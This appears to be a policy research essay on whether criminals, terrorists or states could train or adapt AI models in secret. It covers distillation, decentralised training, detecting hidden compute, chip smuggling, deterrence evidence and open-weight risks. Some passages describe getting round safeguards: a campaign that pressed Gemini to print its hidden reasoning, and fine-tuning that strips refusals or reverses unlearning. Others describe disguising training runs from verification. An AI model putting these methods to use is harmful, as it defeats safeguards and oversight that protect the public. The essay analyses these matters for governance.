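Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts to Gemini. Gemini normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning. The people behind the campaign tried to make it print the full reasoning by insisting that it think in the user's language. Google concluded from the range of questions that they wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning.

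Such a campaign can require little compute. Suppose somebody fine-tuned a model with 70 billion parameters on 100,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each. By the formula C = 6ND, the training would take 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10⁸) ≈ 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 58 chip-hours, and would cost little more than $100. The teacher's answers would cost more than that. A serious attempt to reproduce a whole range of abilities would need far more answers, but it could still cost much less than training from scratch.

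The saving depends on two other models, though. The student in this example is a 70-billion-parameter model that somebody else paid to train and probably published as open weights. The teacher runs on a service whose owner can notice 100,000 strange prompts. Distillation is therefore cheap, but it isn't fully private unless the teacher is also an open-weight model.

Anthropic regards distillation as a way for China to avoid some of the effect of chip controls. In his July statement, Amodei says that distillation cannot give China models as good as or better than America's, but can bring the Chinese frontier to within a few months of the American one. Anthropic sells access to one of the models being distilled, so it has a commercial interest in stopping the practice, and the statement does not explain how he arrived at "a few months". He also says that many of the companies involved publish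 the weights of their models. A criminal can therefore benefit from a distillation campaign without running one, by downloading the resulting model.

### Training across many sites

In 2023 Jeremy Howard suggested that volunteers might link their gaming machines to train a model. This now works, but on a small scale. The difficulty is that chips training a model together have to keep exchanging updates, and a home internet connection uploads only about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek V3 over such connections would take 5,000 years with the simplest method.

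Engineers have found several ways around this. One method, DiLoCo, lets each group of chips train separately for up to 500 steps before sharing its updates. Others compress the updates or split the model between machines. All of these methods reduce the model's quality. Going from one group of chips to eight under DiLoCo has the same effect as losing a third of the compute, and a simple extrapolation to 10,000 groups suggests a developer would need six times as much compute for the same result.

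By December 2025, the largest models trained from scratch over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than Grok 4. Epoch AI judges one of these models, INTELLECT-1, to be about as capable as a coding model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The largest active training network it found could perform 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second. At that speed, a training run the size of GPT-4's would take more than eight months, even with no loss of efficiency.

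Such projects have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. If that continued while the frontier grew fivefold a year, they would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch expects them to run out of willing participants first. The most favourable comparison Epoch makes with a volunteer project is to Folding@home, which simulated proteins for medical research and at its peak could have completed a GPT-4-sized training run in about 100 days.

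Folding@home reached that size because it advertised for volunteers in a good cause, which a terrorist group cannot do. A group might recruit people under a false pretext or hijack their machines, but it would then depend on thousands of computers whose owners could discover the project or switch the machines off. Internet training lets people without a data centre build models, and it weakens rules that apply only to large sites, but it is a poor way to keep a project secret.

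A government or large company can instead distribute training across a few large sites joined by fast private connections. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run divided among a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. The aim was to get enough electricity, but the method could also help hide a run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that governments have found AI training attractive to regulate because it happened in a few conspicuous places. Ten sites of 1,000 chips each are much harder to find than one site of 10,000.

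### What gives a hidden project away

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how detection gets harder as a data centre shrinks. They measured size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and must shed as much heat. It may occupy only 2,000 square metres, but it needs rows of cooling towers or large water chillers, which look odd beside such a small building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hotel or supermarket. At 100, the whole site fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

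Their evidence for the limit comes mainly from Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single analysis using public information, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records, similarly, can help find large data centres but not small ones. Data centres draw a steady load through the night, when most commercial buildings use less, though cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, few enough to check one by one. A 100-kilowatt load is hard to pick out among millions of ordinary business customers. A state can also avoid the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*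 notes that reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

The GPT-4-sized run in the first table would draw 13 MW, just enough for satellites to find it. A developer could instead use 1,000 chips for 19 months. But if efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer who waited a year before starting would need a third of the compute and finish sooner. After three years at that rate, 370 H100s could do the work in 58 days on about half a megawatt. Satellite images and electricity bills are therefore becoming less useful for finding developers who reproduce old models, though they still help to find those trying to match the frontier.

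Purchase records can help reveal a hidden cluster whatever its building looks like, because only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips, their memory and the machines that print them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. They expect that most of the rest could be traced too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. It is not very reassuring, since a million H100s could repeat the GPT-4 training run in about 14 hours if someone managed to connect them all. The missing chips probably belong to many small owners, but the records can't confirm this.

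All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a developer could put 100,000 chips on the seabed, but that large training runs need so much hands-on repair that maintenance crews might expose the site. Mines would be easier to work in, and easier still would be an ordinary industrial building, where equipment could arrive in normal deliveries and staff could come and go without arousing suspicion.

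Staff are a risk to any secret project because they can talk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes paying them to do so, as a US financial regulator does. The regulator gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The paper also suggests asylum for informants and their families, and sting operations in which investigators pretend to recruit for a secret project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) predicts that informants and records of who holds each chip will remain useful even when a developer spreads training over many small sites. But a group of five committed people with one container of chips is much less exposed to informants than a project with hundreds of engineers.

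A developer might instead train the model in a known data centre and claim that the chips are only answering customers' questions. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes software that looks for the rhythm of training in power-meter readings taken at least twice a second. Against most disguises, the software recognised training in at least three-quarters of five-minute windows. Some disguises worked better but slowed the training or made it less effective.

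Long runs are easier to detect because a day contains 288 such windows. Even a disguise that reduced the chance of detection to 1% per window would fail within a day about 94% of the time, if the windows were independent. False alarms accumulate in the same way, and some innocent workloads resemble training. The method could catch a company cheating at a site it had declared and allowed to be metered, but it could not locate undeclared sites.

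Published estimates of how well a covert project could hide are few and speculative. In Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and track each other's chips. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the group thinks the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. A comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a related estimate, with an 80% confidence interval, that a competent Chinese effort could obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. The group says its members disagreed and remain very uncertain.

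Even a small percentage can be a large number of chips, and the same discussion gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for the secret project, before accounting for the chance of detection. On the assumptions used above, that many chips could complete a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in about ten days. The estimates also assume a future with a treaty, inspectors and competent enforcement, without which a secret state project would face less scrutiny.

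### Smuggled chips

Nvidia chip smuggling is the best available evidence on whether determined buyers can get controlled hardware. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of the AI compute in China.

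Epoch reached this figure in two ways. It first added up publicly alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted them for false allegations and shipments that may never have reached China, then scaled the total up for undiscovered cases. Its second estimate multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each might sell. The two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close. The first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have uncovered, which Epoch puts anywhere from 10% to 80%. Without any discount, 282,000 known chips would imply a total of about 350,000 if 80% had been uncovered and 2.8 million if 10% had.

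The known cases range from a student with six chips to the alleged scheme at Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that prosecutors accused a senior vice president and two others of arranging for a company in Southeast Asia to order $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went on to China. The accused allegedly forged documents and set out fake equipment for inspectors to count. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes much the same route in four prosecutions. A front company buys the hardware legally, the paperwork names a buyer who never receives it, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends it on to China.

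Many chips got past the controls, but the controls made smuggled chips more expensive and harder to obtain and maintain. In Epoch AI's table, one dealer's chips sold for about twice the manufacturer's price and another's for about a quarter more. An order of 2,400 was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia's staff. Nvidia told AP that it provides no service or support for diverted systems, and a spokesman quoted in Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* said it does not repair them either. Nvidia has reason to make smuggling sound futile, but a lack of repairs is a handicap in a large training run. On Epoch's figures, China ended 2025 with roughly 9% of the world's AI compute, including smuggled chips, though its government had also discouraged some legal imports.

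Prosecutors charged the Super Micro defendants in March 2026, only after the alleged shipments. Epoch remarks that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because one arrest can reveal years of earlier deals. Such evidence helps to punish the sellers, but by then the chips are already in use.

These cases are better evidence about Chinese companies than about terrorists or criminal gangs. The buyers had hundreds of millions of dollars and lived in a country where reselling the chips is legal. Export controls would not stop a gang in Texas from ordering the same servers from a legitimate dealer. Its obstacles would be the price, the need for staff and the chance that somebody would ask what the servers were for.

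### What each kind of attacker could train

From the figures so far, we can roughly estimate how long a private developer would have to wait before it could afford to reproduce a given model. If a training run costs K dollars today, the developer has B dollars, and costs fall by two-thirds each year, the wait in years is log(K/B) ÷ log 3.

| Budget for the final run | Wait to repeat a $28 million run (GPT-4) | Wait to repeat a $700 million run (Grok 4) |
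|---|---|---|
| $100 million | None | 1.8 years |
| $10 million | 0.9 years | 3.9 years |
| $1 million | 3.0 years | 6.0 years |
| $100,000 | 5.1 years | 8.1 years |

The wait is counted from the original training. Cheaper chips would shorten it, and secret methods would lengthen it. If experiments and failures tripled the total cost, the wait would be exactly one year longer.

An individual with $100,000 would be able to train a model as capable as GPT-4 in about 2028 and one as capable as Grok 4 in about 2033. Even these dates assume that the person can do the work of a whole team and rents chips from a provider that can monitor their use. For training from scratch, Premise 2 is therefore false for nearly all individuals today. It may become true for skilled individuals, but only for models that are years out of date.

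Some criminal groups could find $10 million, and they could probably hide a small cluster, since 1,000 chips in a warehouse would not be noticeable from above. But they would have to recruit specialists who can earn a good salary legally, and their model would be some years behind the frontier. Criminals already prefer models that other people have built, so the investment seems hard to justify. A gang might still train a small specialised model for a narrow purpose, which the general estimates here do not rule out.

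A rich terrorist group might accept a financial loss that no criminal business would, but recruitment is a bigger obstacle for it. Any engineer it approaches could become an informant, and intelligence services are already looking for its money and members. Fine-tuning or distilling an existing model is a more plausible private project than training one from scratch, because it needs perhaps one or two competent people and a few chips. A state sponsor could remove most of these obstacles, but the relevant capability would then be the state's.

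A poorer state under sanctions could aim for a cluster of 10,000 chips, since smugglers have allegedly moved that many in a single case. With that cluster, it might be able to repeat GPT-4's training in two months, or train a considerably better model with newer methods. Matching the frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips, and at that scale the chip supply is the main constraint even for the richest countries. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* reaches this conclusion for the United States, predicting that a national project would find enough electricity more easily than enough chips.

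China has the money, the specialists and, by Epoch's estimate, about two million H100-equivalents, so it could train a strong model in secret, and premise 2 holds for it. That model might not equal America's best. China's army also does not appear to rely on secret training alone. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, based on thousands of Chinese military procurement documents from the past three years, finds that the army has been acquiring advanced American chips. It has also been buying models trained on American chips or distilled from American models.

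## What cybercrime and secret weapons programmes show about deterrence

Some groups that could train or adapt a model in private might still decide the risk was not worth taking. Premise 1, that malicious actors do not obey rules about AI, implies that the risk would deter none of them. Hardly anyone has studied how AI offenders respond to the law, but criminologists have studied other offenders for decades. Two secret weapons programmes, one run by a superpower and one by a religious cult, show how far people can get when they ignore a prohibition and nobody checks on them.

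### When an offence pays

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed that people decide whether to commit a crime much as they decide whether to make an investment. In the simplest form of his model, someone will offend if B > C + pF, where B is the benefit, C is the cost of carrying out the offence, p is the chance of punishment and F is the penalty. B, C and F are all measured in money.

Suppose a fraud would bring in $10,000 and cost nothing to carry out, and the offender runs a 1% risk of a penalty equivalent to $200,000. The expected penalty is $2,000, so the fraud is profitable. If the software it requires becomes hard to get and costs $9,000, the total expected cost rises to $11,000 and the fraud is no longer profitable. The price of the software alone would not have been enough, because it would have left a profit of $1,000.

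The access cost also makes the police's job easier. While the software is free, the chance of punishment has to exceed 5% before the fraud stops being worthwhile. Once the software costs $9,000, anything above 0.5% is enough. Even at that price, an offender who expected to make $50,000 would carry on unless the chance exceeded 20.5%. The same rule can deter some criminals and not others, so finding a few who ignore it doesn't show that it has failed.

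Attempts can also fail. If s is the chance of success, the condition becomes sB > C + pF, and a fraud that works half the time is worth only $5,000 on average. Deterrence by punishment raises p or F, while deterrence by denial raises C or lowers s. For a terrorist who is willing to die, pF may matter little, but a lower s still makes an attack less attractive. Offenders act on their own estimates of these quantities, which may be badly wrong.

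### Why being caught matters more than the sentence

In this formula, a 1% chance of a $200,000 penalty deters as much as a 10% chance of a $20,000 penalty. Real offenders seem to care more about the chance of being caught than about the size of the penalty. Nagin (2013), in *Deterrence*, reviewed the evidence and found that increasing police presence consistently deters crime, whether by hiring more officers or deploying them better. Making long prison sentences even longer has at most a modest effect.

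Nagin, in *Deterrence*, a later book chapter with the same title, discusses five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing:

- In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail gave people who owed court fines a powerful incentive to pay.
- California's "three strikes" law threatened people with two serious convictions with 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of similar people who had been tried for a second such offence but convicted of a lesser one.
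- Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent deterrent effect.
- Young people in Florida did not offend noticeably less when they turned 18 and faced adult courts.
- In a national survey, young men who reached the age of adult responsibility thought their chance of going to jail for stealing a car had risen by 5.2 percentage points, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

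Nagin concludes that the first few months of a sentence probably deter more than the same number of months added to a long one. He also refines the old principle that certain punishment deters more than severe punishment. He thinks the certainty of being caught is what matters, partly because people can lose their reputation or job after an arrest, whatever the court decides. The penalty still has to be unpleasant, but it does not have to be extremely severe.

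Becker's full model is consistent with this result if offenders enjoy taking risks. The result also matters for budgets. Durlauf and Nagin hold constant the chance of punishment multiplied by the sentence length, and ask which combination of the two is cheapest, given that catching people requires police and punishing them requires prisons.

Most of this research concerns ordinary crime, where the sight of a police officer signals a risk of being caught. Someone who runs a modified open-weight model at home sees no officer. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises Nagin's work for policymakers, states that even very harsh punishment deters little if criminals think they are unlikely to be caught. This supports premise 1 for offenders who work in private, but not for those who need an account with a company, a large delivery of chips or a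 public website.

Police can also deter crime without arresting anyone. *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police* (2015), which Nagin co-wrote, models how police affect crime by changing the supply of attractive opportunities. A burglar who finds that the easy houses are now risky has fewer crimes worth committing, even though the sentence for burglary is unchanged.

### Attack-for-hire services

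Denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working, are a good test of online deterrence because researchers can count them. Services called booters sell these attacks for $10 to $20 a month. Their customers need no technical skill, and some are teenagers who want to disrupt an online exam or knock an opponent out of a game. Booters are similar to the criminal resellers of AI because they rent out a capability that their customers could not build.

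In 2019 Collier, Thomas and colleagues published *Booting the Booters*, which they believed was the first academic study of police action against booters, services that sell denial-of-service attacks. Many of these attacks bounce traffic off badly configured computers belonging to other people. The researchers used records from decoys that looked like such computers and logged the intended victims. They also collected the running attack totals that booters advertised on their own websites.

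They fitted a regression model to weekly attack counts from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the upward trend and for seasonal patterns such as school holidays. They then looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's predictions and found five, each of which followed a well-known event.

| Event | Estimated fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
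| UK court sentences a man over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| US court sentences a co-author of the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

The largest fall in attacks followed a sentencing, but the researchers give it little weight because other events may have disrupted the market at the same time, the effect varied a lot between countries, and several other court cases had no detectable effect. They conclude that publicised prosecutions do not consistently reduce attacks. Closing many booters at once, or the forum where they advertised, reduced attacks for longer.

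Because the researchers found the drops before matching them to events, some matches could be coincidences. Differences between countries make coincidence less likely. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell significantly in the United States and several European countries but not in Russia. In the Netherlands, attacks rose by 146%, which the researchers attribute to reprisals against the Dutch police who had led the operation.

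Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, studied the FBI operation independently, using traffic data from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. They too found only a temporary reduction, and saw one booter quickly resume business at a new address. Collier and colleagues say this estimate was smaller than their own, perhaps because the study covered only a few months and did not adjust for seasonal variation.

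#### Warning adverts

The cheapest intervention was a campaign by the UK's National Crime Agency. From December 2017 to June 2018, it used Google adverts to tell people in Britain who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets because the two countries had similar booter communities. The slope of the trend in attacks on Britain fell from 3.2 in 2017 to -0.1 during the campaign, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Attacks on Britain started growing again after a spike in August.

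Collier and colleagues think the adverts undermined a common belief that using a booter was harmless and more or less legal. They doubt that the adverts worked by changing calculations of risk, and the adverts did not threaten anyone with a longer sentence. The same approach might also put off a teenager who wants to try an AI hacking tool, but it is unlikely to affect someone planning a poisoning, who already knows that it is a crime.

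Later campaigns were less successful. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) examined seven that ran in six European countries in 2021 and 2022. They compared how attacks changed in places with and without adverts (a difference-in-differences design) and found mixed effects. The British result is encouraging, but it may not be reproducible.

#### What happened after the largest takedown

Police tried a much larger operation in December 2022. They seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating, and arrested seven people. In May 2023 they seized another 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which they had already targeted in December. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, tracked the results using four sets of attack records, visits to the seized sites and discussions among users.

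The December operation cut attacks by 20–40%, but for at most about six weeks. The true effect may be smaller, because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway. The May operation had no clear effect. Of the 48 booters hit in December, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 hit in May came back.

Most customers did not return to the revived booters, though. The new sites had nearly the same names as the old ones but received 80–90% less traffic. The number of attacks still recovered, so customers had presumably moved to other booters or other methods of attack. Two booters that survived both operations reported more than half of all attacks.

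This is displacement, in which an intervention moves crime elsewhere without preventing it. Collier and colleagues had seen it in 2018, when the FBI closed two of the three largest booters and the third ended up with about 60% of the market. But displacement was incomplete and took time, and some small booters stopped working properly because they could not handle so many new customers.

Because both studies estimate the total number of attacks, their results account for customers who move from one booter to another. If a takedown stops 1,000 attacks at one site and 700 of them take place through another, the total falls by only 300. However, the decoy machines do not detect a shift to other types of attack. Collier and colleagues suspected that some booters had made this shift after the 2018 operation, because the attack totals those booters advertised kept growing while the decoys recorded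 little growth.

PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, and Collier and colleagues cite a study of vDOS which found that only 11% of its former PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin, although they could have learned to use it in an afternoon. vDOS probably remained profitable, but this small obstacle drove away many of its customers.

The buyers were not hardened criminals. Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy or similar service that hid the visitor's address. Judging by their addresses, three-quarters of visitors looked at only one seized site. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may mainly drive out less committed people, leaving a smaller core that is harder to disperse. They also found that forum users were more worried about arrest than five years earlier, even though attacks recovered.

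### A treaty on cybercrime

An international agreement may deter criminals who expect a border to protect them. The Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in 2001, commits its members to passing similar laws and helping with one another's investigations. Hui, Kim and Wang's *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* tests whether the convention reduced denial-of-service attacks.

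The study used a sample of attacks recorded in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. According to a summary published by the Hong Kong university HKUST (2017), 23 of these countries had signed the convention, 12 of them with reservations that exempted them from some duties. The summary gives 11.8% as the average reduction in attacks from enforcing the convention, while the study gives it as a minimum. Countries that enforced the whole convention had up to 68.7% fewer attacks, but those with reservations about international cooperation saw no comparable benefit.

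The treaty's penalties therefore seem to have mattered less than the prospect that police in another country would preserve the evidence and pass it on. That fits with Nagin's work, since cooperation raises the chance of being caught. The study's appendix also quotes a 2008 discussion on a hacker forum in which members who intended to break the law advised each other to learn it and use it to their advantage.

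Displacement limited the gain, since attacks on computers in countries that did not enforce the convention increased. HKUST reports the authors' view that patchy enforcement would have an ambiguous effect at best. Adoption of the convention also wasn't randomised, and countries that adopt such treaties may be improving their computer security at the same time, which could account for some of the reduction.

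An earlier working paper, *Cyber Attacks* (Wang and Kim, 2009), used data from 62 countries and estimated that joining the convention reduced attacks originating in a country by 16–25%. An attack's apparent origin is a poor guide to where the attacker lives, because the attack can pass through a hijacked computer in another country. Still, the two results together make it hard to argue that the law had no influence on these offenders.

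### Biopreparat

Police can do little to a government that breaks a treaty. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it had no inspectors when it came into force in 1975. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

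The Soviet government expanded its programme just as it was accepting the ban. In 1974 it established Biopreparat, officially a civilian developer of medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat worked alongside the army's own laboratories, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), Ken Alibek, later Biopreparat's deputy head, recalls an official telling him early in his career that the treaty forbade such work but that the Americans were surely cheating too. To officials who believed this, the benefit of the weapons looked large, and the expected penalty for making them was close to zero.

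Secrecy made the programme slower and more expensive. Institutes had to do some real civilian work to maintain their cover, and many employees did not know the purpose of their research. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that this secrecy also prevented scientists from learning from one another, which mattered because much of their skill came from experience and could not be written down. A rich state could bear these losses, and the programme still produced weapons.

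Outsiders had one striking clue in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this explanation plausible. Independent investigators could not work in the city until 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

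Satellite images were of limited help because laboratories and fermentation plants also have peaceful uses. The best information came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek left for the United States three years later. Informants eventually exposed the programme, and they might expose a secret AI project too. But Pasechnik defected 15 years after Biopreparat was founded, and an informant who comes forward that late does little to prevent the work.

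### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult led by Shoko Asahara, tried to develop similar weapons without a state behind it. It had assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars and members with university training in chemistry, biology and medicine. Between 1990 and 1995 it attempted several biological attacks, none of which is known to have killed anyone. In one attempt, in Tokyo in 1993, it released material that turned out to be harmless.

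The cult did kill people with a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin. Its attack in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 killed eight people, and its attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 and injured many more. The cult still fell far short of its plans for chemical weapons, which included a factory built to make sarin in enormous quantities.

Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members of the cult, including some in prison, for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a report for the Center for a New American Security. They found that the cult's strict hierarchy helped it start and fund the work but distorted how the work developed. Leaders gave sensitive jobs to a small circle of trusted followers, whose loyalty did not make up for their lack of experience. Secrecy also made it difficult to seek outside advice. The cult's money and its members' degrees were not enough to make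 the biological programme succeed, but they brought the cult much closer to success with chemical weapons.

The police missed several opportunities. The cult bought its chemicals through front companies, and officers were reluctant to investigate a registered religious organisation. After the Matsumoto attack, police first suspected a local resident who had called for help and whose wife was gravely injured. Japan did not make producing sarin a specific offence until April 1995, a month after the subway attack.

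By the end of 1994, however, investigators had found traces of sarin by-products near the cult's compound, and a newspaper reported this on 1 January 1995. In response, Aum destroyed much of its stock and dismantled equipment. When its leaders learned in March that a large police raid was imminent, they had a batch made hurriedly and attacked the subway, hoping to disrupt the investigation. The threat of arrest thus left the cult with a weaker weapon and gave it a reason to attack immediately.

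Becker's model can explain that reaction. A penalty discourages the next crime only if the offender can still avoid the penalty by stopping. Aum's leaders had already committed murders, so they would have faced severe punishment even if they had given up their weapons.

The cult's biological attacks failed repeatedly, which protected people but did not persuade its leaders to abandon such weapons. Denial therefore did not deter them in the usual sense, but a technical obstacle can still be valuable against a fanatic who has no idea how unlikely he is to overcome it.

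### Governments that gave up their weapons

Some governments have abandoned similar weapons, and a history that left out these cases would make prohibitions look useless. President Nixon ended the American offensive biological programme in November 1969, before a treaty banned such programmes. His government thought that biological weapons added little for a country with nuclear weapons, and that American research might help poorer countries acquire a cheap way to kill large numbers of people.

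South Africa dismantled its six completed nuclear weapons around 1990, as the threats that had led it to build them receded and the end of white rule approached. Libya agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical programmes in December 2003, after years of sanctions, secret talks with Britain and the United States, and the interception of a ship carrying nuclear equipment. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new authorities reported undeclared chemical weapons that his government had hidden.

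Iraq shows that inspectors with real powers can help expose a secret weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN gave inspectors access to Iraqi sites and documents. Iraq denied having had an offensive biological programme until July 1995, when the inspectors' evidence about its imports forced it to admit to one. It revealed more after a senior official defected the following month. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991, although it kept lying about the programme for years.

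The governments that gave up their weapons in these cases did so because the weapons had become less useful, or because keeping them had become more expensive or more dangerous. None did so only because a treaty required it, but a prohibition can still help by giving inspectors a right of entry or other governments a reason to impose sanctions.

We cannot tell from these examples how often prohibitions work against states. There is almost no evidence of governments that the treaty deterred from starting a programme, or of those whose programmes remain secret. Historians mostly know about violators who were exposed and governments that announced a change of course. We can infer from the Soviet case that a treaty without inspections did not stop a determined superpower, but we cannot infer that most governments cheat.

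### How far these findings apply to AI

The results for penalties apply to some malicious users of AI more than others. Police have a reasonable chance of finding criminal resellers, as they do with booters. They are much less likely to catch someone who uses a downloaded model at home, and a longer sentence is unlikely to make up for the lower risk of being caught. Premise 1 is therefore roughly right for some actors, but the booter and treaty studies contradict it as a general statement about people who break the law.

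The evidence on restricting access is more encouraging. Losing a forum or a payment method, or facing hard technical work, stops some people who are willing to offend. The closest parallel for AI is the safeguards on commercial services, which frustrated many members of criminal forums. A takedown of AI resellers might also reduce misuse for a few weeks, and repeated takedowns might keep casual buyers away. The booter studies give no reason to expect that a single operation would reduce misuse permanently.

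The parallel with AI models is weaker because people who have downloaded a model keep it, whereas customers lose a booter when police seize its website. In the earlier example, a $9,000 access cost and a $2,000 expected penalty made a single $10,000 fraud unprofitable. But if the offender can use the same software for ten frauds, the access cost falls to $900 per fraud, and his average profit is $7,100 after the expected penalty for each. If he gives a copy to a friend, the friend may pay nothing for access.

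A rule that makes access difficult is therefore more useful before a model has spread than afterwards. Removing a dangerous model from the main hosting sites might still discourage people who have not yet downloaded it, much as losing PayPal as a way to pay discouraged booter customers.

The weapons programmes also differ from AI because they needed expertise that could not simply be copied. Aum could buy equipment but could not copy years of laboratory experience, and Biopreparat had to train its specialists. Anyone who copies a finished AI model gets the results of its developers' work without hiring them, but may still lack the materials and practical skills needed for a weapon. An organisation that trains its own frontier model in secret is closer to Biopreparat's position, because it needs specialists of its own.

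The time scale may also be shorter for AI. Biopreparat remained a threat for decades, so even late exposure had some value. A secret AI project could finish training in a few months, before an informant had come forward or a government had decided what to do about a suspicious building. If its developers then published the weights, closing the project would not undo the release.

No published study appears to have measured whether a law aimed specifically at AI has changed offenders' behaviour. Chip smuggling is evidence about export controls, and the complaints on criminal forums are evidence about companies' safeguards, but neither is a test of a criminal law on AI. Researchers could, for example, study the effect of the US Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

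To test it, researchers would need reliable counts of these images from before and after the law, and a comparison with places or offences the law did not affect. They would also need to distinguish people who had stopped making the images from those who had moved to private channels. Researchers who study booters can use decoy machines to count attacks, including those no one reports. Researchers have no comparable way to count what people do with an AI model on their own computers, so they could not tell whether a law had a substantial effect or none.

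## What an open release adds to an attacker's options

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker can copy the model and no longer depends on a company that could refuse his requests or close his account. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of leading models since 2023. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), a developer who releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, control who has access, improve safeguards after someone gets around them, and withdraw the model.

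Refusals are easy to remove, as the thousands of uncensored models on Hugging Face show. Attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge ("unlearning") have not lasted much better. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, note that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that an attacker who wants to remove refusals can get the safeguarded model itself to write the training examples. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, developed the framework with Z.ai, which publishes the open-weight GLM models, so the warning comes partly from a company that releases open models itself.

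Only one team has to do this work, because everyone else can download the result. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on tools that others have made, from skilled developers, professional teams and well-funded organisations. A developer who publishes weights cannot choose which of these groups can use them.

### What attackers still need

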